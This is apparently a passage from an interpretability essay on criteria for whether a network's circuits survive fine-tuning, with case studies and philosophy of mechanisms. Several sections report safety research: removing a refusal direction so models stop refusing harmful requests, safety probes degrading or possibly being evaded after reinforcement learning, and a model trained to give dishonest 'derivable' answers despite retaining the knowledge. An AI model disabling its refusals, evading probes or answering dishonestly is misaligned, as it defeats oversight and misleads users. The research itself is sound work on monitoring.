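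Congruity also depends on how much detail we include in the algorithm's description. If we describe the threshold network in one step, as "output how far *x* lies outside the interval", both versions implement the algorithm and the criterion only compares behaviour. If we count every activation as a variable, hardly any other network implements it. Sun and Toneva call the spread of an algorithm's possible implementations its interpretive compression, and a researcher in effect sets it by choosing which parts to alter. If we lower *s* to 0.3, the network still checks both sides and adds the results, but its threshold is 3.33 instead of 1. Whether it still implements the same algorithm depends on whether the description includes the threshold's value.

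### Several explanations of one network

As shown above, a test may accept an algorithm the network doesn't use. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked more broadly whether the usual tests pick out a single explanation, even in a network small enough to search completely. They borrowed the term identifiability from statistics to mean that there is only one explanation.

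They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR has many equivalent formulas, such as "one or the other, but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first." These two formulas give the same answers through different intermediate steps, much like the two procedures for the threshold network.

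They then searched in both directions that researchers use. Starting from circuits, they ran every part of the network by itself and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. Each had on average 536 consistent interpretations, meaning ways to label its neurons as logic gates. Starting from algorithms, they tested two of 56 candidate formulas and looked for places in the network where an interchange intervention always gave the right answer. They found 159 such alignments, including some for each formula.

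Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the typical count from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. No network had exactly one interpretation of a circuit. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the counts, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

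These totals overstate the problem for the algorithm criterion. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, but the criterion ignores location, so many of the 159 alignments count as the same under it. A problem remains, because only two formulas were tried and both passed, although they differ.

Later work suggests that redundancy depends on the network and the task. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* also trained small networks on logic tasks. Wider layers greatly increased the number of equivalent circuits, while methods that push a network to use fewer connections were only weakly related to uniqueness. Language models are wide, which suggests more redundancy, but they also learn many tasks at once, which may reduce it.

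Direct evidence from language models is limited to particular circuits. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of neuron groups like those reported in published demonstrations, using models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident. In one of its experiments, setting neurons to zero and replacing them with values from another input led to completely opposite conclusions about the same neurons. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* interprets its results, from models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, as a sign that non-identifiability persists beyond toy networks.

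### Agreement that comes from the search

Suppose a network supports two algorithms equally well and a search returns each half the time. Searches before and after training would then agree only half the time, even if training changed nothing. This resembles rerun noise in circuit discovery, except that more data doesn't reduce it, because both answers pass the test.

In practice, researchers are more likely than chance to find the same algorithm in the base and tuned models because of how they choose what to test. Méloux and colleagues note that researchers have no systematic way to choose candidate algorithms, so they usually propose one or two by hand. Someone who believes the base model uses a certain algorithm will naturally test the tuned model for the same one. If the candidate passes both tests, the model may have kept its algorithm, or the candidate may fit almost any network that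 solves the task.

The threshold network shows the second possibility. Imagine that training somehow turned the original network into the two-stage version.

| procedure tested | accuracy before | accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| size-first | 100% | 100% |
| two-sided, replacing *over* | 100% | 75% |

A researcher who tested only the size-first procedure would conclude that the algorithm had survived perfectly. But the network did not compute the size of *x* until after training, so the finding reflects how little the procedure requires.

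### Stricter tests

One response Méloux and colleagues suggest is to require a full causal abstraction, which has to account for all of a network's states and justify leaving any part out. This rules out some false matches but not others, as in the threshold network example. They doubt that preferring the simplest explanation would be enough, because rejecting a quite different account for using one more neuron seems arbitrary. In their experiments, simplicity didn't single out one explanation.

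An easier improvement is to stop averaging the score over all inputs. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) starts from an imperfect alignment and sorts the inputs into groups within which interchange interventions work. Applied to the 75% result in the table, this would separate positive numbers from negative ones, since the two-sided procedure fails only when a swap crosses between them. A researcher would learn far more about what changed from this grouping than from the drop in the score. The method cannot help with the size-first procedure, which has no failures to sort.

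Testing every possible set of components, where feasible, removes the influence of the search method. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) trained 30 small recurrent networks to track whether a string of binary digits contains an odd number of ones, and computed the effect of swapping every possible set of hidden units. All 30 were 100% accurate. The smallest set that carried the answer at least 90% of the time had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. The paper also computed the effect of swapping each of the 16,384 subsets of 14 attention heads in GPT-2 small and in five models that differed only in their random starting weights.

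A smallest set found this way depends only on the model, the inputs and the cut-off, so a change after further training could not be an accident of the search. But the search covers only the chosen heads, and each additional head doubles the number of subsets. It also identifies which parts carry a variable, but not what algorithm they carry out. When researchers sample input pairs instead of testing all of them, halving the gap they want to detect takes about four times as many tests, so small changes between a base model and its tuned version would take many tests to confirm.

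### Accepting a set of explanations

Another response is to stop requiring a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues describe a dispute in which defenders of distributed alignment search argued that its explanations are good enough if they can be used to predict and control what the model does. On this view, it doesn't matter that several explanations pass the tests, as long as they all work.

Studies so far disagree on whether these circuits are interchangeable. The circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* were, but *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which varied the analysis in ways a reasonable researcher could defend, reports that its own were not. If two accepted explanations make different predictions, choosing either one carries a risk that the passing score doesn't show.

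For judging persistence, though, a set of explanations can be more useful than a single one, because we can compare the sets for the two models. In the threshold example, both procedures pass the tests on the original network but only one passes on the two-stage version, so the set shrinks, which shows that something changed. We can't find the complete set for a language model, since nobody can list all the algorithms it might be using. But we can test two or three plausible alternatives on both models, and a claim that the algorithm survived would be much stronger if those alternatives failed in both.

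This seems the best of the available responses. Stricter tests narrow the set but don't reduce it to one, and no one has yet shown that congruity can distinguish a tuned model that kept its algorithm from one that merely stayed close to its base.

A researcher can also avoid the second search by learning an alignment on the base model and applying it unchanged to the tuned one. This is feasible because activations from one model often work in the other, as Prakash and colleagues showed by patching between Goat and Llama. If the alignment still scores well, the match can't be the result of a new search. A spurious link in the base model could still carry over, so researchers still need to test rival algorithms.

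A low score is harder to interpret. If *h1* and *h2* swapped, the frozen alignment would fail even though the algorithm was the same. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that an abstraction carries over to a rewritten version of a network only together with the translation between the two versions. Finding that translation requires another search, so we can't tell from a failed frozen alignment whether the algorithm has changed or only moved.

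## What each criterion allows one to predict

A researcher who asks whether a circuit survived usually wants to use what is known about the base model to predict the tuned one. The prediction rests on an extrapolation argument:

1. The base model contains mechanism M, which produces behaviour B in situations S.
2. M survived further training.
3. Any model that contains M produces B in S.
4. So the tuned model produces B in S.

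The conclusion follows only if "M" means the same thing in steps 2 and 3. Suppose B is the answer 1 at *x* = 2 in the threshold network, and training lowers *s* to 0.3. If M is a pair of units with particular weights, step 2 is true, but step 3 is false because the units now give 0. If M is a circuit that makes its network answer 1 at *x* = 2, step 3 is true by definition, but step 2 is false. No single reading makes both steps true. A researcher who checks the weights for step 2 but thinks of the function in step 3 will accept both and wrongly predict the answer 1.

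This mistake is easy to make because step 2 is easiest to establish under a weak criterion, while step 3 is plausible only under a strong one. Lee and colleagues showed that the toxic neurons in GPT-2 medium had almost the same weights after tuning. That isn't enough to predict toxic text, because the neurons also have to fire, and they fired less after tuning.

Researchers can check a useful criterion in a few situations and use it to make predictions about others. The strictest criterion, which defines survival as producing B in every situation in S, leaves nothing to predict, because nobody can establish step 2 without first observing the conclusion.

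Step 3 also leaves out the rest of the network. The evidence for this step usually comes from experiments on the base model, where other components supply M's inputs and use its output. It is safer to claim that any model produces B in S if it contains M, feeds it the same inputs and uses its output in the same way. Researchers then have to check the extra conditions in the tuned model. The *s* = 0.3 network fails the condition on inputs, and the wrapped network, in which a unit *w* cancels the circuit's answer, fails the condition on outputs.

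### What survival supports under each criterion

If a circuit's weights are unchanged and something else suppressed the ability, restoring the circuit's inputs should bring the ability back quickly. Raising *s* from 0.3 to 1 repairs the threshold network at once, and some of the letter-counting models that Jain and colleagues retrained recovered their old task quickly. Unchanged weights don't show that the tuned model still has the behaviour, or that a bypass explains its loss. Yang and colleagues found that quieting the toxic neurons accounted for only a minority of the drop in toxicity.

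If two models give the same answers to 300 prompts drawn at random from some source, we can be 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than 1% of prompts from that source. This prediction doesn't cover other kinds of input, such as the stamped digits on which the backdoored image model failed, or the models' behavior after further training. For example, the original threshold network and the two-stage version agree on every number, but after more training on positive numbers alone, they differ at -3.

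If feature directions match, tools built on them should also work on the further-trained model. These tools include steering vectors and probes, which are linear classifiers that read a property from a model's activations. A match doesn't show that any later component uses the direction for the behaviour in question. Ward and colleagues found similar directions in Llama-3.1-8B and its reasoning-tuned version, but steering with them produced backtracking only in the tuned model.

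Overlap mainly helps a researcher decide where to look in the tuned model. If most of the old components reappear, removing them will probably affect the task, because circuit discovery selected them for their effects. Overlap doesn't predict the direction of the effect. When Chhabra and colleagues trained a model on wrong answers to a name-completion task, the same heads stayed in the circuit but began to promote the wrong name.

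If a component has kept its causal role, patching or removing it should have the same kind of effect as before. Predictions about the whole model are less reliable, because training can add other components that do the same job. For example, removing the Value Fetchers brought Llama close to chance on the box task, but it did not do the same to Goat.

Only the algorithm criterion lets us predict typical errors on unfamiliar inputs, since a procedure makes the same mistakes whichever components carry it out. A model that counts the letter *b* by counting *a* and adding 1 will be wrong on any string that doesn't have exactly one more *b* than *a*. But we can't tell from the algorithm which component to remove. After a swap, removing *h1* from the threshold network affects negative numbers instead of positive ones. The prediction about errors also fails if the test was too lenient. For example,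 the size-first procedure fits both the original network and the two-stage version, which make different errors after more training.

### The verdicts side by side

The table applies the six criteria to versions of the threshold network, judged on the inputs 2, 0.5 and -3, and to published cases. "Yes" means the circuit counts as the same under that criterion. A dash means the study's evidence doesn't settle the question. For the threshold network, the direction column refers to the signal *a* and the sum *y*. The two-stage version is assumed to use the addresses of *h1* and *h2* for its first stage.

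| version or case | weight | behaviour | direction | overlap | causal role | algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| units swapped | no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| units rescaled | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| *s* = 0.3 | yes | no | yes | no | potential only | depends on detail |
| two-stage version | no | yes | yes | partly | no | no |
| wrapper *w* added | yes | no | yes | no | yes, up to *y* | yes, up to *y* |
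| second output added | yes | yes, old output | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Lee and colleagues: toxicity in GPT-2 medium | yes | no | yes | – | weaker | – |
| Prakash and colleagues: boxes, Llama to Goat | – | improved | – | 75% kept | groups yes, some heads no | probably |
| Chhabra and colleagues: name completion, wrong answers | – | no | – | mostly | no | no |
| Rojas Nunez and colleagues: science, reinforcement learning | – | partly | – | 68% kept | – | – |
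| Ward and colleagues: backtracking | – | no | cosine 0.74 | – | – | – |
| Wang, Dravid and colleagues: mathematics in Olmo | – | depends on opening | – | – | – | – |
| Abdulsalam and colleagues: grammar puzzles | – | no | – | – | – | no |

None of the published rows is complete, so disagreements like those in the top half could go unnoticed in real models. For the threshold network, the direction column is the least informative because it is "yes" in every row, including the two where the answers changed. The overlap column matches the behaviour column most closely there, because circuit discovery keeps components that affect the output. The results of Chhabra and colleagues show that this agreement doesn't always hold.

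The circuit in the second-output row meets all six criteria, although the tuned network does something the base network didn't. Meeting all six therefore doesn't show that training added nothing.

### Truthfulness carries over and refusal mostly doesn't

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct published test of transfer. It compares Llama-3.1-8B with two tuned versions, one that had only supervised fine-tuning and Meta's fully trained Instruct model, which wasn't made from the supervised one. It also reports similar tests on Mistral-7B.

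For truthfulness, they asked each model whether statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" were true. They subtracted the average activation on false statements from the average on true ones and used the resulting direction as a probe. They built each probe on five sets of statements and tested it on a sixth. On the Instruct model's activations, the base model's probe scored between 2.3 percentage points below and 3.8 points above the Instruct model's own probe. For the supervised model, the range was 0.4 points below to 2.2 points above.

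Du and colleagues then used the direction to flip the models' answers between "TRUE" and "FALSE". They measured how far steering moved the probabilities, as a share of the largest possible move. In the Instruct model, this share was 0.66 to 0.90 with the base model's direction, depending on the statements, and 0.62 to 0.88 with the Instruct model's own direction.

The result for refusal was different. The refusal direction in each model came from comparing activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. Removing the direction should make a model stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it should make the model refuse harmless ones. The table gives the share of 100 test requests that the model refused. A response counted as a refusal if it started with a phrase such as "I can't".

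| model and test | no intervention | model's own direction | base direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| supervised, harmful requests, direction removed | 99% | 79% | 99% |
| Instruct, harmful requests, direction removed | 98% | 1% | 95% |
| supervised, harmless requests, direction added | 1% | 100% | 85% |
| Instruct, harmless requests, direction added | 0% | 100% | 8% |

The base direction was almost useless in the Instruct model, and Du and colleagues conclude that it has limited forward transfer. In the supervised model, adding the base direction worked nearly as well as adding the model's own, but the removal test shows little, since removing even the model's own direction left 79% of refusals in place.

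The base model refused only 21% of harmful requests before any steering, so its direction may mostly represent the harmfulness of a request, which later training linked to refusal in a new way. Ward and colleagues' result on backtracking and the threshold network's second output follow the same pattern.

Du and colleagues also tested two predictions that go beyond directions. To map where each model stores factual knowledge, they patched activations from true statements into the same model's runs on false ones. The tuned Llama models' maps correlated with the base model's at 0.979 or higher. They also patched activations between models. Patching base activations into a tuned model almost always restored the right answer, but patching tuned activations into the base model often failed. So predictions from the base model to a tuned one were much more reliable than the reverse.

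Their other test concerned entropy neurons, which change how confident a model is without changing which word it ranks as most likely. The base and tuned models shared most of these neurons, with similar weights, but differed in confidence, so overlap did not predict behaviour in this case.

### Probes for harmful requests

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tests whether a safety probe trained on a model also works on that model's successors. The study trained probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, using 450 XSTest prompts. The safe and unsafe prompts contain the same alarming words, as in "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". It then applied each probe, unchanged, to two successors of its base model, the developer's instruction-tuned model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek had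 trained on R1's answers.

The probes were scored by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random unsafe prompt above a random safe one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. On the base models, AUC ranged from 0.878 to 0.931. On the successors, it changed by between -0.011 and +0.027, although the direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees. Larger rotations did not come with larger drops in AUC.

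The rotation alone should cause some loss. If the safe and unsafe prompts formed two equally round clouds of points, a probe whose direction is off by an angle θ would keep cos θ of the separation between them, or 87% at 30 degrees. Given their angles, the probes on the reasoning models should have kept 82% to 86%, but they kept 88% to 98%. Part of the rotation is probably in directions that the probe doesn't read.

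Tsatsos also built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How". These rotated by similar amounts in the reasoning models. A cosine of 0.82 between a base direction and its tuned version can therefore be ordinary, and it is weak evidence of whether a probe has failed.

The ranking carried over to the reasoning models better than the cut-off did. On a second collection, OR-Bench, the base models' probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. When applied to the reasoning models with the same cut-off, they flagged 38% to 68%. An auditor who checked only the AUC would miss the extra false alarms. The probes' advantage over a text-only classifier also shrank on this collection, to 0.03 in one model, so the probes partly detect alarming wording.

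### Probes after reinforcement learning

Tsatsos left out models trained only by reinforcement learning because the available ones had barely changed, with activation cosines of at least 0.9998. Probes would have transferred to them, so the result would have been uninformative.

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) compared the directions that separate mathematics problems from factual questions in Qwen3-0.6B and in a public version trained by GRPO, using 200 of each kind of question. The directions before and after training had an average cosine of about 0.45, or an angle of 63 degrees. A new probe fitted to the trained model still separated the two groups perfectly. Nabi concludes that the information persisted while its direction changed, and notes that neither finding shows whether the same computation persisted. The task was easy, since a classifier based on the words alone reached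 an AUC of 0.99. The study also didn't run the old probe on the trained model, so it doesn't show whether that probe would still have worked.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites a less favourable figure for transfer from Taufeeque and colleagues (2026), who tested probes outside the domain they were trained on. After reinforcement learning that never penalised the model for triggering a probe, the average AUC across four models was 0.376. An AUC below 0.5 means a probe ranks cases the wrong way round more often than not. The models varied widely (standard deviation 0.261), so the average doesn't describe any one of them well.

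*Drop the Act* (2026) used a probe to detect reasoning that a model writes after it has already settled on an answer. It also used the probe to filter the training signal, which might have taught the model to evade the probe. On programming problems, however, the probe's AUC stayed at 1.000 throughout training.

When a probe drifts, researchers may be able to repair it without labels. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) fitted an affine map, a linear transformation plus a constant, between activations on the same text before and after more training. The map restored the probe's performance in all nine cases.

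### When a circuit seems to be gone

It is a mistake to reverse the extrapolation argument and conclude that the tuned model has lost the ability because M did not survive. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied a case where this mistake is easy to make. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles that ask whether a conclusion can be derived from given facts and rules. They deliberately rewarded the answer "derivable" even without a valid proof, but rewarded "underivable" only when a checker accepted the justification. In ten runs, the model ended up answering "underivable" on at most 20% of the puzzles where that was right.

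By the behaviour criterion, the ability to recognise underivable puzzles had almost disappeared. But a probe of the model's activations, fitted before reinforcement learning and then left unchanged, still separated underivable puzzles from derivable ones in all ten models, with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.99.

With its original cut-off, the same probe misclassified 55% to 98% of the underivable puzzles. Training had moved their scores past the cut-off but kept them separate from the scores of the other puzzles. Someone who checked only the probe's accuracy would have seen that it matched the model's wrong answers and concluded that the model had lost the distinction. In runs where the model ended up honest, including some where it had collapsed and recovered, the original cut-off still gave 91% to 99.6% accuracy.

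The probe shows that the information is there, but not that the model could still use it to solve the puzzles. To show that, researchers need an intervention that brings the behaviour back.

Failure under the other criteria is just as ambiguous. Weights may change through a rescaling that doesn't affect what the model computes. Overlap may drop because circuit discovery is noisy, or because the search found a different one of several circuits that perform the task. When a head loses its role, a backup head may fill it. An alignment learned on the base model may fail because the same algorithm now runs elsewhere in the model.

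A stronger test of whether an ability is gone is to retrain the tuned model on the old task and compare how fast it learns with a control model that never had the ability. Jain and colleagues did this with story twists, which the tuned model relearned faster than the control. Relearning no faster than the control would have been good evidence of loss, though a different prompt or a longer search might still have revealed the ability.

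### Predicting a later, stronger model

Developers often want to know about a model that doesn't exist yet. If M survived the training that turned the base model into the current version, they may expect to find it in the next one. This assumes that the next round of training will affect M as the previous rounds did, and a single comparison between two models is weak evidence for that.

Survival needs to have been measured by the same criterion over several rounds of training. If the weights stayed the same in one round, the attention heads in another and the answers in a third, this doesn't show that any single property survived all three.

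Any criterion with a cut-off also allows small changes to add up. A cosine of 0.9 between successive versions of a direction is an angle of 26 degrees. If each of four rounds turns the direction by that angle in a new, perpendicular way, its cosine with the original falls to 0.9⁴, or 0.66. If all four rounds turn it the same way, the angle reaches 103 degrees and the cosine is negative. Similarly, a circuit of constant size that keeps 68% of its heads in each round could have as few as 36% of the original heads after two. Researchers should therefore compare each version with the original as well as with its predecessor.

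The chance of losing M in a further round is also very uncertain after only a few rounds. Suppose rounds of training were independent, each with the same chance of losing M, and M survived three out of three. That chance could be as high as 63%, at the 95% confidence level. If M survived ten out of ten, the limit would be 26%.

The study by Chhabra and colleagues comes close to the design needed, because it followed the same heads in GPT-2 small through successive stages of training. The heads' roles reversed when the model was trained on wrong answers and went back to what they had been when it was trained on correct ones. Comparing only the first and last versions of the model would have missed the reversal.

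Real training rounds also differ from one another. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) reports training three models to refuse harmful requests by supervised fine-tuning, by fine-tuning on written safety reasoning, and by preference optimisation. The method changed how the models computed refusal, and training on reasoning produced a distinct kind of computation in all three models. A circuit's survival through supervised fine-tuning is therefore poor evidence that it will survive a later round that uses reasoning.

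Narrow training may also be a poor guide to the effects of broad training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied 33 models trained on narrow material, such as false facts about baking. The difference between a model's activations before and after training revealed the subject of the training, even on the first few words of unrelated web text. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of this trace, which the paper attributes to overfitting. Goat and FLoat, the arithmetic models that supply much of the evidence on causal roles, were also trained narrowly, so results from them may not hold for a chat model.

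If the later model is trained from scratch, it shares no weights with the earlier one, so the question is whether the two have similar circuits, not whether a circuit persisted. Trott suggests five ways circuits in such models might correspond: their function, their position, when they develop, how they interact with other components, and the region of weight space they occupy. In the Pythia models, heads that attend to the preceding token appeared earlier, developed faster and reached higher peaks in larger models. A researcher could extrapolate that trend to make a prediction, which is safer than assuming that the larger model has the same circuit, but the trend covers only models of up to 410 million parameters.

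### What a persistence report should state

In *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (February 2026), Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues propose standards for a related task, explaining why a model's behaviour changed between versions. Given a sequence of checkpoints and a measured behaviour, they define a behavioural shift as a change in the measure of more than a stated amount between one checkpoint and the next. They argue that researchers should explain the change itself, because separate explanations of the two models don't show what training did.

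They list ten requirements in four groups:

- Comparability: researchers use the same prompts and measurements for both versions, locate the change in particular components, and show that it goes with the change in behaviour.
- Validity: the explanation holds up when prompts and random seeds vary, and it is specific to the training in question.
- Actionability: experiments can test the explanation, and it identifies something that developers can adjust.
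- Monitoring: the explanation says when the change began, traces each claim to its data, and separates correlation from causal evidence.

After a small instruction-tuned Qwen model was trained on bad medical advice, the number of its answers to 93 descriptions of emergencies that recommended urgent care fell from 27 to 10. A placebo model, trained in the same way on correct advice, gave 34 such answers, so the fall wasn't a general effect of fine-tuning.

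They then replaced the tuned model's activations in the third-to-last layer with the starting model's, which raised the number to 21. The same patch in an early layer had no such effect. They conclude that the late layer is causally involved in the shift. But patching that layer also carries over whatever the earlier layers contributed, so the experiment shows only that most of the change had arisen by that point.

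The placebo mattered even more in a test on Llama-3.1-8B that used only the models' answers. Adding "but it's probably something serious" to a description made the starting model recommend urgent care significantly more often. The phrase had almost no effect on the model tuned on bad medical advice, and no significant effect on the placebo, a model tuned on creative writing. Without the placebo, the first of these results would have looked like damage from the bad advice.

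Ciaperoni and colleagues present their findings as a transition report, which records the two models, the size of the shift, the evidence, the controls and the open questions. In their example, the report lists the time the shift began as unknown because nobody had examined intermediate checkpoints.

Their format can serve claims of persistence too, but it doesn't require a definition of "the same mechanism". A persistence report should state:

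- The models and the training. It should say whether the "base" was already instruction-tuned, and how far training moved the model, since surviving a tiny change is no achievement.
- M, B and S. It should define the mechanism, the behaviour and the situations, including the prompt format.
- One criterion, with its cut-off and level of detail. Heads, groups of heads and layers can give different verdicts, and the prediction must rest on the same criterion as the finding of survival.
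- Baselines. These are the score expected by chance, the score from repeating the analysis on an unchanged model, and the score after placebo training.
- Evidence that the test can fail. The same procedure should return "no" for a pair of models in which training is known to have replaced the mechanism.
- Inputs and readers. An intact circuit has to receive its old signals, and later components have to use its output as before.
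- A prediction made before the test. Researchers should write down what survival implies for inputs or interventions they haven't tried, then report whether it came true.
- Open questions. These include the criteria nobody applied, and whether M survived earlier rounds of training under the criterion used here.

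## Whether any one criterion has priority

A persistence report has to name one criterion, and the choice would be easy if one of the six had priority, meaning that its result held whenever the criteria disagreed. The other five would then matter only as evidence of whether that one was met.

There are four main views on the question:

- The functional view: the same circuit is whatever does the same job.
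- The descent view: the same circuit is whatever training carried over from the old one.
- The prediction view: the right criterion depends on what the researcher wants to predict.
- The degree view: survival comes in degrees, and once we know how much of each property remains, there is no further fact about whether the circuit is the same.

### One circuit and one kind of circuit

If a friend loses a borrowed novel and buys a replacement, the owner has the same novel again but not the same copy. The novel is a kind, which can have many instances, and the copy is a particular, a single thing with its own history. When two unrelated models both have induction heads, they have circuits of the same kind. The claim that a circuit persisted through further training seems to be about a particular, but researchers often support it with tests that identify only the kind.

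The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity Over Time* describes one view of how much a thing can change without ceasing to exist. A thing stays literally the same through accidental changes, such as a new coat of paint on a door, but an essential change ends it. The entry adds that some philosophers find this distinction problematic. We can read each of the six criteria as a proposal about what is essential to a circuit. The difficulty is that we can measure which of a circuit's properties changed, but not which were essential.

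### The functional view

Researchers identify a circuit by the task it performs. Philosophers of science make a similar point about mechanisms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, every mechanism is a mechanism of some phenomenon, and its boundaries depend on what is relevant to that phenomenon. Some call this Glennan's law, after the philosopher Stuart Glennan. If the task defines the circuit, then whatever performs the task in the tuned model would seem to be the same circuit.

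Trott considers this argument as an objection to his own proposal. Neuroscientists compare cells in different brains by several properties, such as gene expression and connections, and his five ways of matching circuits across models, which he calls axes, follow the same idea:

- Functional: the components do the same job. For example, knocking out each circuit changes its model's behaviour in a similar way.
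- Developmental: they appear at a similar point in training.
- Positional: they are in the same layer, or the same proportion of the way through the model.
- Relational: they interact with other components in the same way, such as always sitting in the layer after a certain type of head.
- Configurational: they occupy a similar region of weight space.

Induction heads do well on the first four, and Trott knows of no study that has tested them on the fifth.

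Trott considers the objection that a match on the functional axis is enough to establish that two circuits are the same. He grants that function is probably the only strictly necessary axis, but argues that the others are still informative, because a researcher may want to explain why circuits with the same function emerged at different times. Agreement on several axes also makes it more credible that two circuits correspond.

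In his study of heads that attend to the preceding token, timing agreed so much better than position that a researcher who had studied one model could have predicted when the heads would appear in another, but not where. He ran 16 training checkpoints of each model on ten short stories and tracked the strongest such head. The curves over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between two random starts of the same model size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. In the smallest model, the heads tended to form in layer 3 for some starts and layer 4 for others, and there was little consistency in position between sizes.

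Trott's reply leaves function with a kind of priority, as the minimum that any claim of sameness has to meet. But the minimum can be very low. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) used a model with three cells and seven connections to simulate a small circuit that produces a three-phase rhythm in the lobster's stomach nervous system. They gave each connection one of five or six strengths and used five or six versions of each cell, which made 20,250,000 different circuits. They compared the results with recordings from 99 lobsters on 15 features of the rhythm, such as cycle length.

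Of these circuits, 452,516, or 2.2%, fell within the lobsters' range on all 15 features. They included every combination of cell versions. One connection was nearly always weak, but each of the others ranged from absent to strong enough to almost fix the receiving cell's voltage. Two circuits with very similar rhythms differed by at least a factor of three in every strength that Prinz and colleagues compared.

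A defender of the functional view can accept this and say that all these circuits are the same in the sense that matters. But *Circuit Stability to Perturbations Reveals Hidden Variability* (Onasch and Gjorgjieva, 2020) reports that circuits with similar behaviour sometimes respond very differently to perturbation. Similarly, the same further training can change the original threshold network and the two-stage version in different ways.

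A defender of the functional view could include responses to perturbation in the definition of function. Prinz and colleagues suggest that fewer of their circuits might pass if they also had to work under the chemical signals that modify the rhythm in a living lobster. But each added requirement makes the definition more detailed, and with enough detail only an exact copy would qualify. The functional view has no rule for how much detail to require. It also leaves open whether "the same job" means the same behaviour, causal role or algorithm, all of which are reasonable readings.

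### The descent view

Biologists often classify body parts by ancestry instead of function. Krickel and Goddu give the standard examples in *Cognitive Ontology in Terms of Cognitive Homology*. A human arm, a cat's foreleg, a whale's flipper and a bat's wing do four different jobs, but they are homologous because they share a basic structure inherited from a common ancestor. A dolphin's flipper and a shark's fin look alike and are both used for swimming, but they evolved separately, so they are only analogous.

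If descent has priority, a head in Goat is the same as the head with the same layer and index in Llama, because Goat's weights came from Llama's. Two heads that attend to the preceding token in separately trained Pythia models are at best analogous. This distinction fits the idea that a circuit is a particular thing with a history. It also helps explain why activations patched from Goat into Llama still worked, which would be surprising if the two models had never shared weights.

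Descent is more literal between models than between animals. Krickel and Goddu report the criticism that almost all traits have to develop anew in each individual, so no trait passes continuously from parent to offspring. A tuned model, by contrast, starts with its base model's weights.

Descent alone is too weak a criterion, because every head in a tuned model descends from the head at the same address in the base model. If descent were enough, every circuit would survive all further training, even training that destroyed its ability. Krickel and Goddu mention a similar gap in biology, where common ancestry doesn't explain what it means for a trait to keep its identity through vast changes.

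To fill the gap, they favour a proposal that DiFrisco, Love and Wagner made in 2020. Its central idea is the character identity mechanism, a process in the embryo that determines which body part forms, while other processes determine the details of its shape. The gene Ultrabithorax is part of one such mechanism in insects. When researchers switch it off, a forewing grows where the hindwing should be. Many varied processes feed into a character identity mechanism, and many others modify the result. The mechanism has no backup, so an animal that loses it loses the body part and is likely to die early. Evolution therefore tends to preserve the mechanism. On this account, body parts in different species are the same if the same mechanism produces them.

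A network's counterpart to a character identity mechanism might be a step that all the information for a task has to pass through. The sum *y* is such a step in the threshold network, but language models look less promising because they often have backup heads or several circuits for one task. The comparison is also imperfect, since a character identity mechanism builds a body part, while *y* is a step in a network that training has already built. The closer counterpart would be whatever in the starting weights and the data causes a circuit to form, and nobody seems to have identified one for a language model. Further training may not preserve it either, because losing the old ability doesn't hurt performance on new data that never require it.

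Descent therefore tells a researcher which components to compare. It doesn't say whether the circuit they made up is still there.

### The prediction view

Even in biology, descent doesn't settle every question of sameness. In *Character individuation*, DiFrisco compares functional, descriptive and developmental ways of deciding what counts as one trait. The three aren't equivalent, and he asks which suits which scientific purpose.

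Philosophers have reached similar conclusions about mechanisms. Craver argues in *Mechanisms and natural kinds* (2009) that convention is an unavoidable part of deciding when two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one mechanism ends and another begins. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on mechanisms, Glennan and Illari find several equally well-founded ways to sort them, including by phenomenon, parts, organisation and origin. Whether two mechanisms are of the same type depends on which type we care about, but once we have settled that, the question has a factual answer.

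On this view the six criteria aren't rivals. Each supports different predictions, and a researcher picks the one that supports the prediction at hand.

If no one criterion has priority, researchers could wait for the results and then choose whichever criterion gives the verdict they want. Choosing the criterion beforehand reduces this risk because it fixes what they measure, and a failed prediction then counts against their choice.

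A more difficult objection is that the view seems circular. To know which criterion supports a prediction about the tuned model, we need to know which properties matter in that model, and that is what we were trying to find out. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle. According to the encyclopedia entry, his solution is to compare a few key points in the process instead of the whole mechanism. Craver has used this idea to argue that bottlenecks are important.

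In the threshold network, the bottleneck is *y*. Comparing its value in the base and tuned versions on a few numbers would reveal the drop of *s* to 0.3 and would correctly show no change if the two units were swapped. It would miss the wrapper *w*, which cancels the answer after the bottleneck. Comparing at one point takes little work, but a researcher also needs some reason to think that nothing changed downstream.

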